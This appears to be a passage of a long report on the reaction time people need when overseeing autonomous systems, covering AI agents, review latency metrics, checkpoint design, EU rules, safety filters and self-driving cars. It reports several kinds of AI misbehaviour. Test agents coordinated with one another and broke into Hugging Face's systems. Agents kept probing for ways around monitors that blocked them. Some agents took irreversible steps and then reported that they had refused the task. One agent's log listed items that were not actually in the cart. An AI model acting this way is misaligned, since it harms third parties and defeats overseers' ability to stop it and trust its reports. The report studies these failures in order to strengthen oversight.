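The agents were therefore active for 22 days after the June alert, and for 11 days after regaining internet access, before OpenAI began to stop them. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's engineers reconstructed about 108 hours of the agents' activity, from 9 to 13 July, and estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the company's detection and response to "earlier this week".

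Nobody could have reviewed the agents' actions one at a time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 of them on 11 July alone, or about 320 an hour. A reviewer who checked 60 an hour would have needed 128 hours to get through that day's actions.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared a message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, so the evidence on how people responded comes from the companies.

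OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which was plenty of time to pause a test, since pausing takes minutes. Staff noticed the alert, looked into it and made a decision, but they didn't understand how serious the problem was. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders of its incident response didn't know what the agents' messages to one another meant, although another team had seen some of them in May. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

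A longer margin alone would probably have made little difference, because the test continued by default and the people on duty saw no need to stop it. Unlike a car on a motorway, a test can stop at any moment without harming anyone. OpenAI could have paused it automatically whenever agents reached something outside the test, and restarted it only once somebody could explain how they had got there. False alarms would have taken up some research time.

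Hugging Face was in a much worse position. It had no warning from OpenAI, so it could start reacting only when its own systems showed signs of the attack.

### Time-to-review-and-patch

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to report how long such responses take. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and they worry that companies are handing more and more of their research to agents that few people check. Their proposed figure is

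time-to-review-and-patch = time from the agent's action to an alert + time from the alert to a person's review + time from the review to a fix

They illustrate it with another incident that OpenAI disclosed. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, and staff ended the run 2.5 hours after that. The whole process took about 2 hours and 48 minutes, nearly 90 per cent of it after the review began. If the company had reported only how quickly its staff open alerts, the figure would have been 3 minutes.

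Pistillo and colleagues also want governments to treat a sudden rise in this figure as an alarm. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a person, clearing them at that rate would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could surely read faster in an emergency, and the 50 partly reflects what the company chooses to send to people, but the number of people who understand these systems can't quickly grow tenfold.

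The figure measures only the required time. To judge whether 2 hours and 48 minutes is fast enough, a company would also need to estimate how soon the agent could cause serious harm. As with drivers, an average would hide the slowest cases.

A company could also improve the figure by dismissing alerts quickly. OpenAI's staff responded to the alert on 27 June, which a record of closed alerts might have counted as a success. Pistillo and colleagues therefore add a second figure. Testers would plant faults in agents' work and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have tested the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

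### Whether reviewers find the errors

Even a reviewer who sees a mistake in time may not recognise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft-led studies that tested this, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web while a person can watch, change its plan or take over.

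In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

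In the next study, participants judged finished answers. When an answer was wrong, they noticed 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who missed an error often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a problem for any display that mainly shows what the agent did, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong number off a page.

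Judging an answer with the flowchart took six and a half minutes on average, although that includes thinking aloud and writing down reasons. At that pace, a person reviews about nine items an hour rather than 60.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster but were hardly more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. With 12 people, the study can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the clearer display seems to have shortened the required time for people who spotted the error, but also to have reassured people who missed it.

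### Deliberate pacing

If reviewers have little time and miss a lot, it matters when they review. Reichel and colleagues propose *deliberate pacing*, which means adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have a real chance to influence its work. They distinguish speed, the amount of software produced per unit of time, from pace, how that speed is spread over time. Suppose two agents each take three hours to write a program. One works steadily. The other designs the program in ten minutes, waits twenty for a developer to read the design, and makes up the time later by doing more work in parallel. Their speed is the same, but only the second lets the developer influence the design before the rest of the program depends on it.

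A team could apply the idea like this:

1. Identify the decisions that a lot of later work will build on.
2. Let the agent work until there is enough information to judge such a decision.
3. Pause it before it carries the decision out, or postpone only the work that would follow.
4. Compare the reviewers' time and the delay with the rework avoided.

Reviews can come too early as well as too late. If a developer has to choose between two databases before the agent has found out how much data there is, they can only guess. A check at one stage also can't always replace a check at another. Careful review of finished code won't help much if the agent misunderstood what the customers wanted.

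Reichel and colleagues base the proposal on 20 sources about slowing down software development, 12 of them non-academic. Most of these sources assume that developers write the code themselves and so can think while they type. Agents may produce the code in minutes, but the thinking still takes as long as before, which is a convincing reason to plan pauses. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review after the work is finished.

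### Where to put the checkpoints

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where pauses would save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. These people usually checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

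For any two neighbouring checkpoints, the model adds up

- the time to confirm the result
- for each step in between, the chance that the first error happens there, multiplied by the time it would then take to find the error, correct it and redo the work.

A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total.

A simplified version of their shopping task gives an idea of the results. The agent has eight steps, gets each one right 87.5 per cent of the time and needs 20 seconds to redo a step. If redone steps are always right, the expected time spent on redoing is

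| Checkpoints | Number of checks | Expected time redoing steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 1 | 68 s |
| Every four steps | 2 | 44 s |
| Every two steps | 4 | 29 s |
| Every step | 8 | 20 s |

A check halfway through saves 24 seconds of redoing work and some time searching for errors, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves. Checking at every step instead of every four steps saves another 24 seconds but requires six more checks. Ignoring search time, each extra check would have to take under four seconds to be worthwhile.

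Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the calculated checkpoints, people finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of them (81 per cent) preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29 per cent when the agent's error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late.

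These results apply to one person watching one agent. If the same shopping agent had to wait in the 12-minute review queue, the halfway check would save 24 seconds but add a 12-minute wait. Participants also saw an error in six of their seven trials, which probably kept them alert. A reviewer who sees one error a week may check much less carefully.

The calculation also removes checkpoints as agents improve. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the halfway check saves only about 3 seconds of rework. Skipping the check makes sense for a shopping list, but not for an irreversible action, where redoing the work doesn't repair the damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting the wrong database, and losing it would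 cost $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000, which easily justifies a few minutes of someone's time, as long as that person would notice the mistake.

### Letting other work continue

An agent that stops completely at every checkpoint puts pressure on the reviewer to hurry. Nannini and colleagues propose holding back only the steps that depend on the pending approval:

1. The agent's software records which planned steps use the results of which others.
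2. When a step needs approval, the software holds that step and everything that depends on it.
3. The agent continues with the rest.
4. After the decision, the software checks the held steps again before they run, because circumstances may have changed.

Suppose an agent has ten six-minute steps, the third needs approval, and only two others depend on it. If the reviewer takes 12 minutes, the agent can do two of the independent steps in the meantime and lose no time.

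It is difficult to decide which steps depend on a step held for approval. Nannini and colleagues would hold only steps that directly use the held step's output. Say an agent is moving a conference to a new venue and needs approval for the booking. Cancelling the old venue uses no output from that booking, so the software would let the agent cancel it. If the reviewer then rejected the new venue, the conference would have no venue. The software should therefore also hold any irreversible step that makes sense only if the reviewer approves the held step.

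### Previews and reversible defaults

A preview shows reviewers what will change before it does, such as the recipients of an email or the owners of the files about to disappear. A reversible default makes the first version of an action easy to undo. The agent saves an email as a draft, for example, or moves files to the trash instead of erasing them. The two work well together:

1. The agent prepares the action, and the reviewer gets a preview.
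2. If a reversible version exists, the agent carries it out straight away.
3. The reviewer has a fixed period in which to undo it.
4. The permanent version follows only after approval, or after a period long enough for slow reviewers.

In the queue with 55 items an hour, one review in twenty takes longer than 36 minutes. If deleted files stay in the trash for 24 hours, nearly all of those late reviews still leave more than 20 hours to restore the files. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the company's live data in seconds. Restricting such an agent to moving data to the trash would leave a similar margin.

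The preview shouldn't come from the agent's own account of what it is doing. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. A preview produced by the shop's website would have shown only two items.

Several participants also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. A reviewer who can only accept or reject may accept something slightly wrong to avoid starting again.

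### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, set out, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- interpret its output correctly
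- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

None of this applies yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, Article 14 won't cover many agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent or a personal email assistant usually isn't.

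Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the article suits fast agents. It assumes that people can follow what a system is doing as it happens, and can halt it or reverse its actions. An automatic shutdown works only if its designers foresaw what should trigger it, and the agent can't return to a safe state if it has already done something irreversible. They also note that the company that makes the system must specify oversight measures, but the organisation using it has no clear duty to implement all of them.

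Nannini and colleagues, who wrote before the postponement, are more optimistic that good design can satisfy the article. They think the article doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance. But if an agent can do something irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable, they think reviewing the action afterwards isn't enough. The system then needs confirmation prompts, ways to undo actions where possible, and limits on automation that the user can adjust.

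Nannini and colleagues' reading is probably more useful to designers, although it doesn't answer the complaint about who must implement the measures. Like "ample time" in the shipping rules, "effectively" has no numerical definition. Oversight could hardly be effective if the stop button works only after the harm is done, so a company could use measured reaction margins to support its claim that it complies. It is unclear whether regulators will ask for them.

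Reviewers also face a risk. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A reviewer with a negative margin is in that position.

### The case for less review

When people are asked for approval frequently, they start giving it automatically. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of agents' work force reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to pass the reviewing to more agents. Better tools won't fully solve this, particularly if reviewers are also losing the skill to judge the work. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 77 per cent of participants disagreed that checkpoints had disrupted their work, but their sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how they would feel after a month.

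This is a good argument against asking for approval often, but a weaker one against asking at all. If an agent handles reversible steps alone and stops only for irreversible ones, the reviewer may see five requests a day instead of five hundred. Planted errors can show whether anyone is still reading the requests, though reviewers may disagree about which ones required them to step in.

Slow review also delays an agent's work considerably. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. If all of that waiting held up useful work, removing it would make the work five times as fast, but some of it is probably people leaving a session open while they do something else. A company will find it hard to keep waiting for human input if its competitors stop. Gardhouse and colleagues add that close oversight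 can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work independently.

How much time to spend on review depends on the mistakes it prevents. Reviewing 100 tasks for ten minutes each takes about two working days. If repairing a mistake also takes two working days, review that prevents fewer than one such mistake per 100 tasks isn't worth the time, and the agent should go ahead without it. Review causes less delay if the agent holds back only the steps that depend on it. The calculation changes when a mistake would harm other people, because the company saves the ten minutes while they suffer the consequences.

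Cyber defence is the hardest case. At the average rate on 11 July, the attacking agents could have taken another 64 actions while one alert waited 12 minutes for review. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, so the peak rate was probably higher. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents.

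During a cyberattack, a person can't approve each defensive step in time. But the first steps can usually be reversible, such as suspending a password or disconnecting a machine, and software can take those at once and alert a person. Disconnecting the wrong machine can also do harm, for example if a hospital ward depends on it, so people should decide in advance which systems the software may cut off without asking.

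However, stopping single actions may not be enough. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors that block agents generally block one action at a time, and that agents keep looking for a way around the block. After a few blocked attempts, the software should pause the whole run. Staff can then take two and a half hours or a whole weekend to work out what happened without the agents getting any further.

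## Training systems to leave others time

Engineers can write a following distance or a notice period into ordinary software. But many AI systems learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards or examples, so nobody directly sets how much time these systems leave other people. Developers can still block a policy's worst actions, penalize it for the trouble it causes or, if it is a language model, describe in words how it should behave.

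### Filtering a learned policy's actions

A *safety filter* checks every action that a policy proposes and replaces the ones that break a fixed rule. As *FAITH* (2026) sets out, the usual filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

filtered action = the permitted action that minimises (distance from the proposed action)²

Suppose the merging car in the first section has a filter that forbids negative reaction margins. Its policy would have it merge at 22 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a driver who is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs 1.8 seconds to react, which gives a margin of −0.3 seconds. The margin reaches zero at a merging speed of about 22.7 metres per second, so the filter makes the car speed up to that before merging.

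This prevents the predicted collision but leaves the driver no extra time to react. The filter changes each action as little as possible, so a policy that favours cutting in will do so at the limit the filter allows. A driver who needs 2 seconds to react still crashes. To protect someone who needs 3.5 seconds, the rule has to use a reaction time of 3.5 seconds, and then the car must reach about 25.1 metres per second before it merges.

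The filter also has to look ahead. Near the end of a slip road, a car's only options may be merging into a gap that is too small or hitting the barrier. The filter must therefore intervene earlier, while the car can still slow down and wait for a better gap.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't make a policy worse at its task, at least in the long run, though researchers have often assumed that filters do. Their perfect filter blocks an action only if it could lead to a situation from which the system can't stay safe forever. If developers train a policy with this filter and keep the filter afterwards, the system never fails, even during training, and ends up performing as well as the best safe policy. This is because the filter allows every safe action, including those the best safe policy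 would take, and proposing unsafe actions doesn't improve the policy's performance.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated car that had to reach a goal between four pillars, or circle quickly inside a square of walls. One filter simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then fell back on its safest behaviour. With this filter, the car had no violations in any of five training runs per task, and its final scores matched or exceeded those of two standard training methods. Another filter used a neural network to estimate whether the situation was safe. With that filter, the car still had some violations, but fewer than with the standard methods.

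These tests had fixed obstacles and no people. With people involved, the filter needs an assumption about how they will respond, and its guarantee covers only people who respond at least that well. Assuming that nobody will ever brake amounts to the over-cautious rule that RSS rejects.

The filter that had no violations worked partly because the simulated car was always safe once it had stopped. On a real road, a stopped car can block everyone else. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a report that six driverless Cruise cars stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes and stopped traffic.

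Imperfect filters have other drawbacks. *FAITH* notes that a policy trained without the filter may perform poorly once the filter starts changing its actions, and that a learned rule can be slow to check when there are many possible actions. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, show that a filter can leave a system circling or stuck short of its goal. They reduce the problem in simulated obstacle courses by adjusting the controller and the filter together. On a motorway, a car with this fault might approach a gap, back off and approach again, so the driver behind could not predict what it would do next.

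Software agents can have filters too. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks an agent's computer commands before they run. It caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but also flagged 10 per cent of valid ones. If an agent sends 1,000 commands and 50 are invalid, the filter blocks about 48 of those and 95 valid ones. Checks that never raised a false alarm caught half of the errors.

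However, a valid deletion command can still leave another team only ten minutes to object. A filter for reaction margins would also need information about who uses the data and how quickly they respond.

### Charging a car for the trouble it causes

A developer can also add a penalty to the policy's reward or, equivalently, to its costs. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed one because self-driving cars were becoming more aggressive as their software got better at predicting people. A car that expects a driver to brake can save time by cutting in front. Sun and colleagues therefore charge the car for the extra cost it causes the other driver:

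courtesy cost = the larger of 0 and (other driver's cost now − other driver's cost under the alternative)

total cost = car's own cost + weight × courtesy cost

The alternative plays the same role as a baseline action. The car gets no credit for leaving the other driver better off than they would be under the alternative, because people mind losses more than they value gains.

Suppose the car's own loss is its delay in seconds and the other driver's loss is the square of the braking they need. The driver approaches at 30 metres per second, the car merges at 22, and the driver's brakes take effect after 1.8 seconds. If the car stays in its lane instead, the driver doesn't brake.

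| What the car does | Its delay | Braking the driver needs | Total cost, weight 0.05 | Total cost, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a 20-metre gap now | 0 s | 5.7 m/s² | **1.6** | 6.5 |
| Waits for a 40-metre gap | 3 s | 1.25 m/s² | 3.1 | **3.3** |
| Waits for an empty lane | 10 s | None | 10 | 10 |

With a weight of 0.05, the car cuts in. With 0.2, or any other weight between about 0.1 and 4.5, it waits for the longer gap. Above that, it waits until the lane is empty.

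A big enough gain can outweigh any such penalty. If the passenger is in a hurry and the car counts each second of delay three times, the total for the 40-metre gap is 9.3, and the car cuts into the 20-metre gap again, even with a penalty weight of 0.2. The driver behind then has to brake harder than the 4 metres per second squared assumed in the first section. The penalty needs a fixed limit beside it, as with lane changes under Regulation 171. In this example, the limit has to rule out the 20-metre gap.

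Sun and colleagues' simulations follow the same pattern. As the weight on courtesy rose, the car left more room when it merged, and the human driver braked less. When the human was driving slightly faster, a courteous car merged behind the human instead.

The choice of alternative also affected whether a self-driving car yielded. In one scene, a human wanted to turn right as the car approached from the left. If the alternative was for the car to keep its speed, going first carried no courtesy penalty, so the car went first. If the alternative was for the car to be absent, or to do everything it could to help, it slowed down and let the human turn.

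Sun and colleagues tested whether people are courteous in this sense by fitting cost functions to 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway and checking them against another 53. Including courtesy made the predicted paths more like the real ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. But a developer who copies the weight people seem to give courtesy will also copy their bad habits, and Sun and colleagues accept that the right weight is hard to set.

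Their car was also courteous to only one driver. In one simulation with a high weight on courtesy, it backed up to block a third car so that the favoured driver could pass undisturbed. A penalty for short reaction margins would need to cover everyone nearby.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) instead measures how far a car makes another driver depart from what they would probably have done without it. This measure captures interruptions well, but it can penalise changes that the other driver would welcome.

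Neither version measures time directly. The driver in Sun and colleagues' model knows the car's plan and starts the best possible response at once. If the driver in the merge above did the same, the 20-metre gap would require braking at only 1.6 metres per second squared. With a weight of 0.2, the total cost would be about 0.5, so the car would cut in. A real driver, who needs time to react, would then have to brake at 5.7 metres per second squared.

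### When simulated people always react in time

When a policy trains among simulated people, the main fault to look for is that they always brake in time. Cutting in then never causes a crash, so the policy learns only that cutting in saves time.

Suppose a policy learns the smallest gap that never causes a crash in training. The closing speed is again 8 metres per second. Every driver's brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the foot reaches the pedal, and the car then slows at 4 metres per second squared. The time real drivers take to reach the pedal follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1.2 seconds and a 95th percentile of 2.4 seconds.

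| Response time of every simulated driver | Gap the policy learns | Real drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 14.4 m | 98% |
| 1.2 s, the real median | 20 m | 50% |
| 2.4 s, the real 95th percentile | 29.6 m | 5% |

A car trained in a simulator where every driver is typical is therefore dangerous for half of real drivers, even though it never crashed in training.

Developers can easily build in this fault by accident. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a driving policy trained in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the simulated human-driven cars had all their safety mechanisms switched on and the learning car had its own switched off. This forces the policy to learn to drive safely itself, but the other cars can also compensate for some of its mistakes. There seems to be little direct evidence of how much trained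 policies come to rely on this.

Training all the cars together doesn't necessarily teach them to leave each other time. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021), some cars learned to cut in and others learned to brake suddenly to let them through. Yielding was the better choice because a crash ended the run and all future rewards. A car that trains in such traffic can learn that others will get out of its way.

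*DriveMLP* (2026) takes the opposite approach and replays recorded traffic that never reacts to the learning car. The policy can't learn to rely on other drivers braking. But if it merges ahead of a recorded car, that car will continue as recorded, even if a real driver would have had enough time to slow down comfortably. This training could make a policy too cautious to merge in dense traffic.

Training with simulated traffic that reacts also seems to improve driving slightly overall. *SimScale* (2025) compared the two kinds of training data on a set of difficult driving tests. When the simulated traffic reacted, scores rose from 43.7 to 44.4 for one model and from 45.6 to 46.7 for another, although there were fewer simulated examples. These scores measure general driving, so they are weak evidence of how much time the cars left others.

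A better remedy is to train systems among people whose reactions vary. *Using Graph-Theoretic Machine Learning to Predict Human Driver Behavior* (2021) adds conservative and aggressive drivers to a simulator that would otherwise use the same driving model for everyone. *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generates varied drivers while trying to keep them all skilled. Training for reaction margins should also include drivers who are unskilled or looking at a phone.

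The slowest people to react matter most, but they rarely appear in training. With the distribution above, about one driver in 1,000 takes longer than 4.4 seconds, so 10,000 simulated merges include about ten such drivers. A designer could draw a tenth of the simulated drivers from the slowest 1 per cent and count each of their crashes at a tenth of its usual weight. This gives the policy ten times as much training with slow drivers without overstating how common they are. Some simulated drivers should also never respond, as happened in DEKRA's takeover experiment. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) similarly adds simulated rare situations to ordinary driving data, and reports that they improve learning.

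A designer could also penalise negative margins instead of only crashes. A policy would then incur a penalty every time it took a 20-metre gap, even when the simulated driver happened to react quickly.

Agents that work with reviewers need the same kind of training. If simulated reviewers always answer within five minutes, an agent will learn that ten minutes' notice is enough. Some simulated reviewers should be at lunch, have fifty other requests waiting, or approve everything without reading it.

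### Agents that learn to consider or empower people

The considerate agents described earlier count others' expected rewards as well as their own. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried a version of the key-sharing test in which the second agent arrives only after the first has left. As the caring coefficient rose, the first agent went from returning the key to carrying extra wood to the factory. Carrying the wood lost it 12 points, even though the second agent could have fetched the wood and lost no more than that. The two agents' combined score was highest at a middle value of the coefficient.

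In that version, the agent receives a penalty for its effect on others only when it finishes, so it may have a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty, later penalties count in full, and the agent has a way to finish from every situation. Designers should probably penalize a software agent for each burden as it causes it, since people may need to react long before the task is over.

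They also compare ways of weighing several people's interests. In one example, an agent has to decide where to leave a doll for six agents in different places. It can move the doll closer to most of them, put it where the longest walk is as short as possible, or leave it where it is because moving it would make one agent worse off. The second option is closest to designing for whoever has the smallest reaction margin.

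These are all small grid worlds. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply a related idea to coding assistants based on language models. Many assistants write a long block of code that contains a wrong assumption, and the programmer accepts it and then has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues train an assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. The method doesn't require knowing what the programmer wants:

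1. Cut an existing program off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely the next piece of the program is, for each possible length.
3. Find the longest piece whose probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that piece and then stop.

The reasoning is that predictable code gives the person who writes it little influence over the result, which is what empowerment measures.

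Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others, with a language model playing the programmer. When Gemma played the programmer, a small assistant trained this way helped solve 17.6 per cent of the problems, against 7 per cent for the best alternative. When a large Llama model played the programmer, the figures were 28.2 and 17 per cent. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of words.

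They also ran a study in which 18 people tried the new assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

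The length and number of suggestions matter most for reaction margins. Multiplying them gives about 9,100 characters per person for the new assistant and 27,400 for the other, so people had about a third as much text to check with the new assistant. But the study didn't test whether they found more mistakes. Simply making fewer, shorter suggestions might also have pleased them.

All the tasks were competition-style programming problems, which have a clear right answer and affect nobody else. An assistant that gives its user more influence may also reduce a bystander's influence, as Yang and colleagues found with assistants that move boxes.

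### Written norms for language-model agents

A filter or a numerical penalty can't cover every situation a language-model agent meets, so developers also describe in words how the agent should behave and train it to follow the description. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. The document also recommends controlling side effects to reduce the harm from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

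Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules in guiding Claude. For long tasks, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) encourages Claude to avoid long waits, such as by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It recommends special caution before destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. Anthropic also considers it crucial that people can oversee its models and stop them from acting. Claude may openly object to an instruction to stop from someone with the authority to give it, but it shouldn't lie or sabotage anything to keep going.

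After announcing that it wanted to build AI that stays subordinate and controllable (Digital Watch, *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*), Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

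These norms mostly protect the people an agent works for, and none specifies how long to wait. An agent could get its user's approval and still delete 400 snapshots with ten minutes' notice to the team that needs them. A more useful norm might require the agent, before an irreversible step, to find out who else may need to object, estimate how long they need, and wait at least that long. Training examples could pair two versions of the same deletion. In one, every owner has already agreed and the agent should go ahead. In the other, someone still uses the data and the agent should wait.

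*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to test whether agents know when not to act. For example, an agent that has to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one should check that the seat is available before cancelling. The paper tested 17 leading models in four agent programs and concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

Some agents took an irreversible step and only then said they refused the task. A record that ends in a refusal suggests that nothing happened, so a reviewer may not look for damage until it is too late to repair.

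*AgentAbstain* doesn't test any company's written norms, and published tests of whether models leave third parties enough time to react are hard to find. OpenAI reports that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training on this helped them stay within their limits longer. It also built a monitor that watches the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction in a similar way, so a monitor like this might have stopped it before she had to run to her computer.

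### Predicting when users will step in

An agent instructed to ask "where appropriate" must still judge when that is. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) try to learn this from what users do. Their dataset, CowCorpus, records 20 people who each worked with an agent to complete 20 web tasks, such as finding a flight or a used car. It contains 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people.

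People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and deal with web pages the agent couldn't handle. Guo and colleagues found four styles of intervention: some users rarely stepped in, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves.

They then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. The paper reports that accuracy improved by 61.4 to 63.4 per cent (meaning percentage points) over the same models without this training, which were very poor. One of them, Gemma, rose from 23.9 to 85.3 per cent. But users intervened at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicts "no" also scores 85.3 per cent.

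One of the paper's more informative measures is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the right moments without too many false alarms. A model that always predicted "no" would score 0. The trained Gemma scored 0.30, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.29 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.26. The training therefore made a small open model about as good as larger ones from 2025, but all of them often missed the right moment.

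Guo and colleagues also built an agent that asks for help only when the model predicts that the user will step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than the original group had rated an agent without this feature. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier agent, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gain.

The training data show when people stepped in, which may not be when they needed to. If a user is distracted and misses a mistake, the model learns that the agent was right to continue. Guo and colleagues had to leave out the users who never stepped in, because they had no interventions to predict. An agent trained on those users' behaviour would never pause, although they may be the people who most need it to.

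A developer could instead ask people to review the recordings and mark where someone should have stepped in. Until they have done so, it seems safer to let such a model add pauses but not remove the ones before irreversible steps.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Training a system to leave more time can also make it too cautious. *Work in Progress* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) described a Waymo van whose repeated, tentative attempts to change lanes seemed to confuse other drivers. One passenger said his van sometimes missed motorway exits. Waymo said it had already spent months making its vehicles more "assertive".

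By late 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed a bigger change in Waymo's cars. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, explains that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck should go around it, even if it has to cross a double yellow line. One regular passenger had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but was now happy to take Waymos downtown.

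Others objected to the more aggressive driving. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel. Police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Another resident said she didn't entirely trust the cars to judge when bending a rule is safe. *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, by Wilkins, argues that the change undermines the main case for self-driving cars, that they are safer than people.

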